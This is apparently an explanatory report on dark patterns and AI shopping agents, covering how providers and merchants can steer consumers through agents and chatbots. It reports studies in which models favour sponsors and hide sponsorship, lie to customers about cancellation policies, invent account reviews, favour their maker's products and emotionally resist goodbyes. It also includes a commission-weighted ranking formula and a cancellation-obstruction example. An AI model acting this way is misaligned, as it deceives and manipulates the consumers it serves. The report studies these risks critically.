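# Dark patterns and consumer agency when AI agents act for consumers

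## Dark patterns, AI agents and the parties to a delegated purchase

A dark pattern is a design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise have made. Familiar examples from online shops include travel insurance added to the basket without the shopper asking for it and a countdown clock that restarts when the page reloads. Until recently, only human shoppers encountered these designs. Companies now also offer AI agents, software that pursues a goal given in ordinary language by planning and taking actions, such as making a purchase. When someone delegates a purchase to an agent, the agent encounters the shop's dark patterns first, and the company that runs the agent can also bias the choice.

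### What counts as a dark pattern

The term "dark patterns" comes from a blog post, *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010), which Brignull wrote while collecting examples for a conference talk to fellow designers. Designers already used the word "antipattern" for the results of laziness and error. Brignull wanted a name for bad design made carefully, and with a good understanding of psychology, to trick users. His examples included low-cost airlines that slipped insurance into the basket, mailing lists that demanded a long-forgotten password before anyone could unsubscribe and, outside the web, supermarkets that bundle products in different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices. He left out plain scams because he was concerned with trickery by "above-board products and services". The website he founded that year, now called Deceptive Patterns, has dropped the word "dark", but many researchers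 and regulators still use it.

Most definitions depend on intent. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) requires that designers "knowingly" confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) also requires intent, which excludes merely clumsy design, and requires the trick to be part of the interface, which excludes phishing. But intent is hard to establish from outside, and it may be absent when software tuned to raise sales arrives at a misleading layout by trial and error. The definition at the top of this section covers that case because it is based on effect. It is separate from the legal tests for manipulation.

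Cuvin and colleagues sort dark patterns into six categories. They adapted the seven categories in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) by merging urgency with scarcity.

| Category | How it works | Shopping example |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds a cost or product without clear consent | An order for a bouquet picks up a vase |
| Urgency | Invents time pressure or scarcity | "Only 2 left", with a full warehouse behind it |
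| Misdirection | Uses colour, size or wording to hide an option | A bright "Protect my order" button above a faint grey "No, I'll risk it" |
| Social proof | Shows misleading or made-up popularity | A notice that 37 people are viewing the item, with a number picked at random |
| Obstruction | Puts barriers in front of what the merchant would rather not see | A subscription that starts online and ends only by telephone |
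| Forced action | Presents an unwanted step as the price of the wanted one | A shop that appears to require an account before it will sell a pair of socks |

Mathur and colleagues examined 11,286 English-language shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, about 11%, according to the summary in *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022).

Widespread use of a design by shops does not prove that it works. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested whether dark patterns work by offering people an identity-theft protection service that did not exist. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception at the end. Some participants saw the offer without dark patterns, some with mild ones, and some with aggressive ones. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, mild dark patterns doubled the acceptance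 rate and aggressive ones roughly quadrupled it.

A later experiment by Strahilevitz and other colleagues bears more directly on delegation because it tested whether people can defend themselves. More than 1,700 participants, matched to the US adult population, made six privacy choices while signing up for what looked like a new video streaming service. The researchers told half of them to pick the most protective setting every time. Some participants faced repeated prompts to reconsider, less visible information, defaults that shared more data, or extra clicks to choose privacy. These designs shifted choices even among participants told to pick the most protective settings. Vigilance is therefore a weak defence, and an agent that reads every line without losing attention looks like a better one, provided that it acts in the shopper's interest and the page does not mislead it too.

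### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot can recommend a good cheap kettle, but the shopper still has to visit the shop, check the price and pay. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, Britain's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), describes agents as systems that go further by breaking a goal into subtasks, fetching live data and carrying out actions such as payments, and that may store a memory of past dealings with the user.

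According to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, an agent differs from a chatbot with web access because it works in a loop. An AI model reads the situation and picks an action, surrounding software carries it out (such as by clicking a button or filling in a form), and the model then works from the result. The loop runs until the task is finished or the agent needs a human.

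How often it needs a human is a matter of degree, and the DRCF distinguishes five levels. In shopping terms they run roughly like this:

- **Tool.** It does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising the reviews of a kettle.
- **Assistant.** It plans a few steps, searches, and proposes a kettle, but leaves the buying to the user.
- **Operator.** Once the user has authorised a limited job, it does the whole of it: it orders the kettle, copes with routine hitches and reports back.
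- **Collaborator.** It starts work without a prompt, for instance by watching the household's bills and arranging cheaper deals, and asks before any high-impact decision.
- **Autonomous actor.** It makes decisions, manages money and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and with a kill switch.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical. An agent's level depends on what it is allowed to do as well as what it can do. For example, a very capable agent that needs the consumer's fingerprint before it can pay is not much more than an assistant when it makes a payment.

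### What shoppers could use by late 2026

Two kinds of agent were available by the end of November 2026. A consumer's agent acts for the buyer, and the company that offers it is called the provider. A merchant's agent deals with customers for the seller.

Merchants' agents had the larger commercial presence. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. That figure explains retailers' interest in these assistants, but it does not show that Sparky made anyone spend more, since big spenders may be more likely to use it.

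On the consumer's side, OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people tap "Buy" inside a ChatGPT conversation. American Bazaar reported that it was prone to errors, that few merchants wanted to pay the fee, and that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. On 13 November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a replacement that lets the company's agents pay by card. At first, it is available only through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, so at launch the agent cannot buy anything without confirmation.

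Other arrangements give the agent more freedom. PayBox, which the payments company MoonPay launched in July, gives a Claude or ChatGPT agent a wallet that the user fills from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. The user can then tell the agent in plain English to buy something from participating merchants, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also plans to loosen its own rules and expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A consumer who sets such limits is choosing an autonomy setting, which determines which contracts the agent must have confirmed before making them.

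Some shops don't admit these agents. Amazon, for example, blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

Surveys can make delegated buying look more common than it is. LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, but "using AI" can mean asking for gift ideas. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

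The caution seems reasonable. In the autumn Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 shopping trips each. According to Wahba, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Agents can make these mistakes without being manipulated, so any experiment on manipulated agents has to separate ordinary errors from the effects of manipulation.

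### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose a ChatGPT Pro subscriber wants flowers. The payment steps below follow Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

1. The consumer asks for a bouquet under $30, delivered on Friday.
2. The agent searches, opens several florists' pages, compares what it finds and fills a basket. If a florist has a chatbot, the agent or the consumer may end up talking to it.
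3. The consumer reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the consumer authorised.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the florist sees the real card details.
5. The charge goes to the consumer's card. The florist delivers the flowers and deals with any return, and the card's usual protection in disputes still applies.

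So even a small order involves the consumer, the agent, its provider (OpenAI), the merchant, the card network, the bank that issued the card and perhaps an agent acting for the merchant.

The safeguard in this sequence is the consumer's approval at step 3, which comes after most of the choosing is done. The consumer sees one basket, but not the florists the agent passed over or why it did so. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved the order, but it doesn't show that the bouquet was the best one for the money. Spending limits will eventually remove the approval step for some purchases. Comparing, accepting terms and paying can then happen almost at once, which the DRCF expects to make an agent's work harder for users to follow.

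### Where manipulation can enter

The provider can steer the consumer, which means moving their choice towards an option that serves someone else. It controls the agent's choice architecture, meaning how options are ordered, framed and preset. If a florist pays the provider a commission, the agent might list that florist first or show no others. The CMA describes a risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant", and its worked example of a shopping and household-finance agent lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the dangers. The consumer may see little sign of steering, because it happens inside the service that was supposed to do the checking.

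A merchant's agent can also try to influence the consumer directly. If the bouquet came with a monthly subscription that the customer now wants to cancel, the florist's chatbot can offer a discount, then a pause, then appeal to the customer's sympathy for the growers. Unlike a fixed cancellation page, it can adapt each reply to what the customer has just typed.

The merchant's page can also mislead the consumer's agent. If the florist preselects premium delivery and the agent submits the form unchanged, the consumer pays for a service nobody requested. Cuvin and colleagues built their tests around this kind of case. If the user asks only for flowers and the agent's order includes the added vase, the dark pattern has succeeded. The term "dark pattern" is about tricking people, so it fits awkwardly when no human has seen the misleading page. But the consumer still pays, and the design still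 displaces the consumer's choice.

These routes can combine. An agent that a page has misled will present a basket with unwanted extras in the same helpful tone as it would an accurate one, and a consumer who trusts the agent may approve it without checking. One company can also be both adviser and merchant, as Amazon is when its own assistant recommends something that Amazon sells.

All of this puts consumer agency at risk, meaning a consumer's ability to form, express, check and reverse their own choices. With the flowers, that would be knowing roughly what is on offer, getting the agent to understand the request, seeing what it is about to buy and why, and being able to cancel the order or return the bouquet. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that EU rules on dark patterns already protect a similar idea, consumer autonomy, which he ties to making an informed decision.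 Delegation complicates that idea because people use agents so that they don't have to be informed about every florist. Delegation can also weaken agency without any deception. The CMA warns that people who delegate for long enough may become less able to spot an agent's errors, or to notice that its choices have drifted from their own preferences.

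## How an agent's provider can steer the consumer

Besides commissions, a provider can earn money from advertising, its own products and deals with particular shops. These interests can bias each decision the agent makes on the way to a purchase.

### Interpreting the request and finding candidates

Suppose a consumer asks an agent for "a good kettle under $50". The agent must either guess what else the consumer wants or ask. A maker of glass kettles might pay for the agent to ask whether the consumer would enjoy watching the water boil. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) works out how a platform could sell such questions. In the paper's model, a chatbot answers an ambiguous query with several follow-up prompts, and the platform picks some of them for their advertising potential. A single auction can cover both the prompts and the ads that follow,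 and charge each winner for the value its win takes from the other bidders. The paper proposes a market design and does not describe a live service. The consumer would see only a helpful question, and answering yes would make the sponsor's kettle a real match for the request.

The agent then gathers candidates, and it can rank only what it finds. The provider decides which shops and data sources the agent searches. If a partner deal leaves out the shop with the best kettle, nothing in the list the consumer sees shows that the shop is missing.

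Paid items can also come from the outside tools that agents call. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for them on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. In November 2026 they found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). This is a lower bound because they could not test servers that require a login, but it suggests that the practice is still rare.

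The ads they found disclosed little. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers checked, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the item. Almost 65% of the links hid their destination. Repeating a query to a tool returned nearly the same ads, but adding an intention to buy changed many of them. The tools' operators, rather than the agents' providers, inserted at least 54% of the ads, but the provider's model still determines whether the consumer sees any label an ad carries.

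### Ranking three kettles

Next the agent ranks the candidates. A simple rule shows how a commission can change the order:

score = fit + w × commission

Fit measures how well a kettle suits the request, commission is what the provider earns in dollars, and w is how many points of fit the provider will give up for one dollar of commission. At w = 0, the commission has no effect.

| Kettle | Fit | Commission | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 6 |
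|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | **80** | 80 | 80 |
| B | 76 | 2 | 78 | **82** | 88 |
| C | 60 | 6 | 66 | 78 | **96** |

B fits the consumer 4 points worse than A but earns the provider $2 more, so B ranks first once w exceeds 2. C fits 16 points worse than B but earns the provider $4 more, so C ranks first once w exceeds 4.

The switch from A to B is hard to notice because B is a good kettle. Fit is a matter of judgement, and an honest agent that gave slightly more weight to noise and slightly less to speed might also put B first. The agent can defend its choice with true statements, and the consumer has no reason to return the kettle. To discover the steering, the consumer would need to know that A was a candidate and how it scored without the commission. A consumer steered to C may be annoyed, because C is 20 points worse than A. A provider that wants commissions without complaints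 would therefore keep w between 2 and 4. Each consumer loses little, but the provider can do this wherever products in its catalogue are nearly tied.

An instruction to favour partners, or training that rewards revenue, can produce the same pattern without anyone writing this formula down. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence in a way that covers all these cases: the probability that the system recommends a product with the intervention in place, minus the probability without it. In the example, raising w from 0 to 3 takes B's probability from 0 to 1. The consumer cannot calculate the difference because they see only the result with the intervention.

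### Describing, choosing a default and buying

Even if A stays at the top, the agent can describe it as "basic" and B as "whisper-quiet". Both descriptions may be accurate, and they would look like ordinary advice to the consumer. Qiu and Mei treat this framing as a deeper level of influence than naming a product, because no sponsored item needs to appear. They rank redirecting people's actions and shaping their long-term preferences as deeper still.

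Slanted descriptions can mislead software as well as people. The conference paper *The Illusion of Choice* tested systems that retrieve documents before answering. Its experiment combined planted false sources with instructions to reframe the evidence, and the share of correct decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for AI agents. Because of the false sources, those figures overstate what a provider could achieve by reframing alone.

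When a consumer leaves a choice open, the agent may default to its provider's own product. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 post on the Free Systems newsletter, reports a test of this with coding agents, which face a similar choice when a programmer asks for a feature that needs an AI model but doesn't name a supplier. Anthropic's Claude Code chose Anthropic's toolkit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the prompt described the rival toolkit as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs.

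Without the software that Anthropic wraps around it in Claude Code, the same Claude model picked Anthropic's toolkit only 22% of the time, so most of the preference came from that software. In one run, the model's written reasoning cited a built-in description of an Anthropic "skill" as grounds for ignoring the rival's better benchmarks. The programmer would see working code and might never think about who supplied its parts.

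The provider can also steer the consumer at the last step, when the agent buys. If no merchant in MoonPay's PayBox sells A, an agent with that wallet may offer B because it can complete the purchase of B, and the consumer sees a convenient "Buy" button. The provider can even interrupt a consumer who has already decided on A and suggest B instead.

### How models behave when a sponsor is involved

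Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily language models favor a sponsor over a user. They set up 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the researchers gave the model two flights with similar schedules, one costing $500 to $699 and the other, from a sponsoring airline, costing $1,200 to $1,500. The instructions were mild. One version began, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", and then listed three randomly chosen airlines. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

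In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper airline by name. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, when it did, how often it failed to disclose the sponsorship. The last two columns below are simple averages of the reported rates across customers and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised it after the customer had chosen another | Did not disclose the sponsorship when raising it |
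|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor least but also disclosed the sponsorship least, so a model that steers less is not necessarily more open. Across all models, the average concealment rate was 65% for sponsorship and 21% for prices. The models influenced the choice through what they selected, emphasised and left out, and the researchers detected no false statements about the flights.

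Wu and colleagues also told the models how much commission the website would earn: 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. They then fitted this equation to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission

Here α is a baseline leaning towards the sponsor, β measures sensitivity to the customer's cost, and γ measures sensitivity to the website's earnings. Most models had a substantial baseline leaning and responded somewhat to the customer's cost, but they responded inconsistently to the size of the commission. In the kettle example, this is like giving sponsored products a roughly fixed bonus, whatever the commission. A provider that wanted to set w precisely would probably have to calculate the ranking outside the language model.

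A one-sentence instruction does not reliably undo the bias either. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's best interests, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Another test told the models to promote two payday lenders if they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. When the user was short of money, every model except Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude did so at most 1% of the time.

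The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the models were just following instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The objection about price is weak here, because the schedules were so similar and the sponsoring airlines were chosen at random. The objection about instructions is right in that the experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or Claude steers anyone in ordinary use. But it does show that a provider could steer consumers with little effort, since the provider writes the instructions.

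Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the models raised a sponsored flight uninvited, the open-weight models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 72% of cases and the OpenAI models in 69%. These concealment rates depend on how disclosure is judged. In an early version of the test, the measured rate was only 3% because the AI judge could read the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure.

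Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. But the model was given the cheaper flight in every trial, and a table can't include a product that the agent never considered. Someone who delegates shopping to avoid comparing products is also unlikely to ask for a table.

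### How the main assistants make money

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's advertising business in February 2026 and reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October the business covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annualised rate at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate projects revenue from a short period over a full year, so a figure based on the busiest shopping days may not last.

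OpenAI says these ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", a policy it calls "answer independence". Ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus or Pro. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

The ads in ChatGPT draw on the user's conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the answer, and a separate one turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads. A language model also reads the chat and suggests candidate ads. It can infer what the user wants from several turns, and an auction helps decide which ads appear, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

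Qiu and Mei compared the official policies of six assistants in May 2026. Their findings for the five besides ChatGPT were:

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping feature | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains each ad's link to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Existing auctions choose the ads |
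| Meta AI | A shopping mode; chats may also personalise ads on Meta's other services | Official pages disclose no paid placement in chats |
| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases inside the service | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placements |

Most of these policies concern the separation of ads from answers. A promise that ads won't affect answers does not, on its face, cover a checkout commission, a partner deal or the company's own products. This separation also depends on someone looking at the screen. When an agent buys a kettle by itself, nobody sees the ad below the answer, so the ad is worth little. The more people delegate, the more reason an ad-funded provider would have to earn money from the agent's choice of what to buy.

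### Steering tailored to the person

The provider need not use the same w for everyone. It could set a low w for a consumer who reads reviews and a high w for one who needs a kettle today. The CMA paper *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that more detailed and persistent personalisation could make steering less visible. Two friends who compared their results would expect differences because their tastes differ, so they might not notice the steering.

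Models may tailor their steering to the customer without being told to. Wu and colleagues described some customers as professionals such as neurosurgeons or law-firm attorneys, and others as warehouse or fast-food workers. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time to the first group and 49% to the second. Part of the gap may reflect the purpose of the trip, since the first group mostly travelled for leisure and the second for urgent family or work problems. The gap also means that a model's guess about someone's income affects the quality of its advice, even if sparing people who have less money may look kind.

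Agents could also enable surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to set a price for an individual customer. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents a "dream scenario" for this because they get more data, trust and access. An agent may know the consumer's budget, their deadline and whether they have looked elsewhere. If a shop learned that the consumer's limit was $50, it could charge them $49 for a kettle that it sells to others for $38. The flight experiments don't test this, because the fares stayed fixed while the recommendation changed.

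OpenAI has promised to keep conversations private, not to sell data to advertisers and to let users turn off ad personalisation, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines advertising plans for ChatGPT access*. Those promises limit what advertisers receive but, as Qiu and Mei note, still allow OpenAI to use past chats to choose ads. Even without any sale of data, an agent can reveal a consumer's spending limit by typing "under $50" into a shop's search box.

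### Whether competition and subscriptions prevent steering

Providers have reason to limit steering, because consumers who feel cheated can leave. The CMA calls trust "a competitive asset". Subscriptions should strengthen this incentive, because a satisfied subscriber is worth far more to the provider than the commission on one sale.

Competition discourages the switch to kettle C far more than the switch to kettle B, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and would otherwise stay for another year. Losing them would cost the provider $240, ignoring the cost of serving them. A $2 commission on B is then worth taking if the chance that it drives the subscriber away is below 1 in 120. C's $6 commission raises the threshold to 1 in 40, but the buyer of a clearly worse kettle is much more likely to be angry.

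Consumers can punish a provider only for steering they notice. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), most participants did not notice that a chatbot was promoting particular books. Users also seem to tolerate advertising they can see. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These are the company's own measures from an early pilot with labelled ads, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to hidden steering.

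Subscriptions can also give a provider a reason to make its service worse for some users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that sells plans with and without ads. Better assistance makes advertising more valuable, because the AI can identify more precisely what the user wants. It also makes the ad-supported plans more attractive, which reduces what other users will pay to avoid ads. The platform can respond by making its middle plans worse. Premium subscribers are then less willing to downgrade, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

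A company that refuses advertising still has an interest in its own products. Anthropic makes the strongest ad-free promise of the six companies, yet Claude Code favoured Anthropic's toolkit even when the prompt described a rival's as better. *The Quiet Bundling* calls a company's preference for its own tools natural, and Anthropic may not have intended the effect. A shopping agent could similarly favour its provider's wallet, delivery service or marketplace, and charging a subscription fee gives the provider no reason to stop preferring them.

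Switching to another agent also becomes harder over time. The CMA warns that consumers may be unable to move their data, preferences or an agent's memory to a competitor. Someone who suspects that their agent favours certain brands would then have to weigh that suspicion against the effort of teaching a new agent their budget and tastes.

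## How conversation can pressure people to buy or stay

A merchant's chatbot can pressure a customer by leaving out a fact or by politely asking the same question five times. This pressure may be harder to document than a faint grey button on a cancellation page, which an investigator can screenshot because every customer sees the same page. The chatbot writes a new reply each time, and any one reply may look harmless.

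### Dark patterns without a layout

Suppose a customer asks a florist's chatbot whether the shop's roses last long. The chatbot can quote the buyer whose roses lasted two weeks and leave out the complaints. It can flatter the customer's taste before suggesting a more expensive vase, or invent a discount that ends at midnight. If the customer hesitates, it can ask the same question again in different words. When someone wants to cancel, it can try to make them feel guilty or delay the cancellation.

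Most of these tactics have equivalents on a web page, but a chatbot can match them to the customer. It can offer a discount to someone who mentions a tight budget, or appeal to guilt when someone says the flowers are for a lonely aunt. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts such patterns by whether they influence what users believe, how long users keep interacting or what users choose.

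Conversational dark patterns are hard to test because their wording changes, so no two participants see the same conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), the researchers fixed the type of each dark pattern and when it would appear, and GPT-4o wrote the dialogue around it. Participants made a choice after each pattern, so the researchers could see whether the pressure had affected it.

### One cancellation, step by step

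Suppose the flower subscription costs $30 a month and its terms let customers cancel online at any time. The florist will take the next payment on Friday. On Wednesday a customer tells the chatbot to cancel.

1. The chatbot confirms which subscription the customer means and says when the last bouquet will arrive. This is ordinary service.
2. It asks why the customer is leaving and says that answering is optional. The florist learns something, and the customer loses a few seconds at most.
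3. It offers the next two bouquets at half price and, in the same message, shows a button that completes the cancellation. This is legitimate retention, because the offer is real and the customer can ignore it.
4. The customer types "no thanks, just cancel". The chatbot offers a two-month pause instead, and the button has gone. Obstruction starts here.
5. It says that the growers will be heartbroken and asks whether the customer is sure. The customer has already answered that question.
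6. It says that the account needs a review before any change, and suggests keeping the subscription for another month. No such review exists. On Friday the florist takes another $30.

Offers become pressure when the customer can't finish cancelling without dealing with them, regardless of how many there are. The florist could have put the discount and the pause in one message, and some customers would be glad to hear about both. *Redesigning Trust* (2026) describes making it harder to leave than to join as manipulation "against a user who has already decided to leave".

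The sixth step resembles a case in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). The researchers had instructed the model, Llama 3.3 70B, to deceive a simulated customer who wanted to cancel a streaming subscription. The model correctly said that the customer didn't have to repay a promotional discount, but then it invented an account review and asked the customer to stay for one more billing cycle.

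One study tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including subscription cancellation. Each model first had to work out what the customer was entitled to from the company's policy and the customer's record, which helps to separate lying from ignorance. The models almost never made false claims when they had no incentive to do so. When they had a business reason to favor the company but no instruction to lie, they lied to entitled customers in about a quarter of cases. When they were explicitly told to deceive, that rose to about 69%.

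The merchant's choice of model strongly affects how often a chatbot lies to customers. GPT-5.5 never lied to an entitled customer in either condition, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so more than half the time when given only the incentive. When models lied about subscriptions, 95% of the lies misstated a policy and 90% pressured or delayed the customer. Both percentages are shares of lies, including those told by models instructed to deceive, so they don't show how often chatbots block cancellations.

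The test also leaves out much of the pressure in the florist example because it counts only false statements. A chatbot could repeat its offer after every refusal and still score zero. The customers were software that the researchers had set up to check claims less often when trust was high, which partly explains why lies succeeded more often with trusting customers.

A chatbot may behave this way without being told to, for example if a merchant rewards it for every subscriber it keeps. The evidence for this is mixed. In the same researchers' small training experiments, rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not significantly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it. Britain's CMA is likely to be concerned about undue pressure whether it comes from code, prompts or optimisation, according to *Agentic AI*, a summary of the regulator's guidance by the law firm TLT.

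### DarkBench and later models

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. The models answered 660 prompts designed to draw out that behaviour, and other AI models judged the answers.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
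| User retention | Tries to become the user's friend, especially by misrepresenting what it is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its own maker's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Shades the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Some categories also don't fit shopping well. "Harmful generation" includes giving users harmful material that they asked for, and "user retention" concerns false friendship rather than blocked cancellations. Kran and colleagues note that they did not cover nagging or confirmshaming (wording the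 option to refuse so that the user feels bad about choosing it), both of which might help a merchant keep subscribers.

Later models score lower, but on a different test. In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues gave 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English to nearly 40 models released up to mid-2025. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. In English, Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning mode on had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%.

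Much of the apparent improvement between DarkBench and DarkBench+ probably comes from the change of test, since the same models scored lower on DarkBench+. GPT-4o scored 55% on DarkBench and 20% on the English version of DarkBench+, while Llama 3 70B scored 61% and 30%. The rate for the user retention category remained high, at 75% in English. Neither benchmark's results include the leading models of late 2026.

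### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying it was leaving.

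The companions responded manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average across all six apps was 31%, or 37.4% without Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting that they had more to tell, and role-playing physical restraint.

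The researchers then tried five of these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and could leave or carry on. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer, but by less.

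Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages across all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In about 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% of the replies were polite, and some people reassured the chatbot as they left.

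The experiments show that one well-timed message can delay someone who has already decided to leave. A long relationship isn't necessary, since the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. But the experiments tested companion apps, not purchasing agents, and staying cost the participants no money. They don't show that anyone would keep paying for flowers, since a customer has more reason to resist when $30 is at stake. However, a customer who gives up for the evening still has the subscription, so delay alone may be enough for the florist.

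Fear of losing customers may not deter companies from using the most effective tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated the app. Needy and coercive messages made them more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. The "one more thing" message had no significant negative effect on any of these measures, although it had kept people talking longest.

### Shopping with a persuasive assistant

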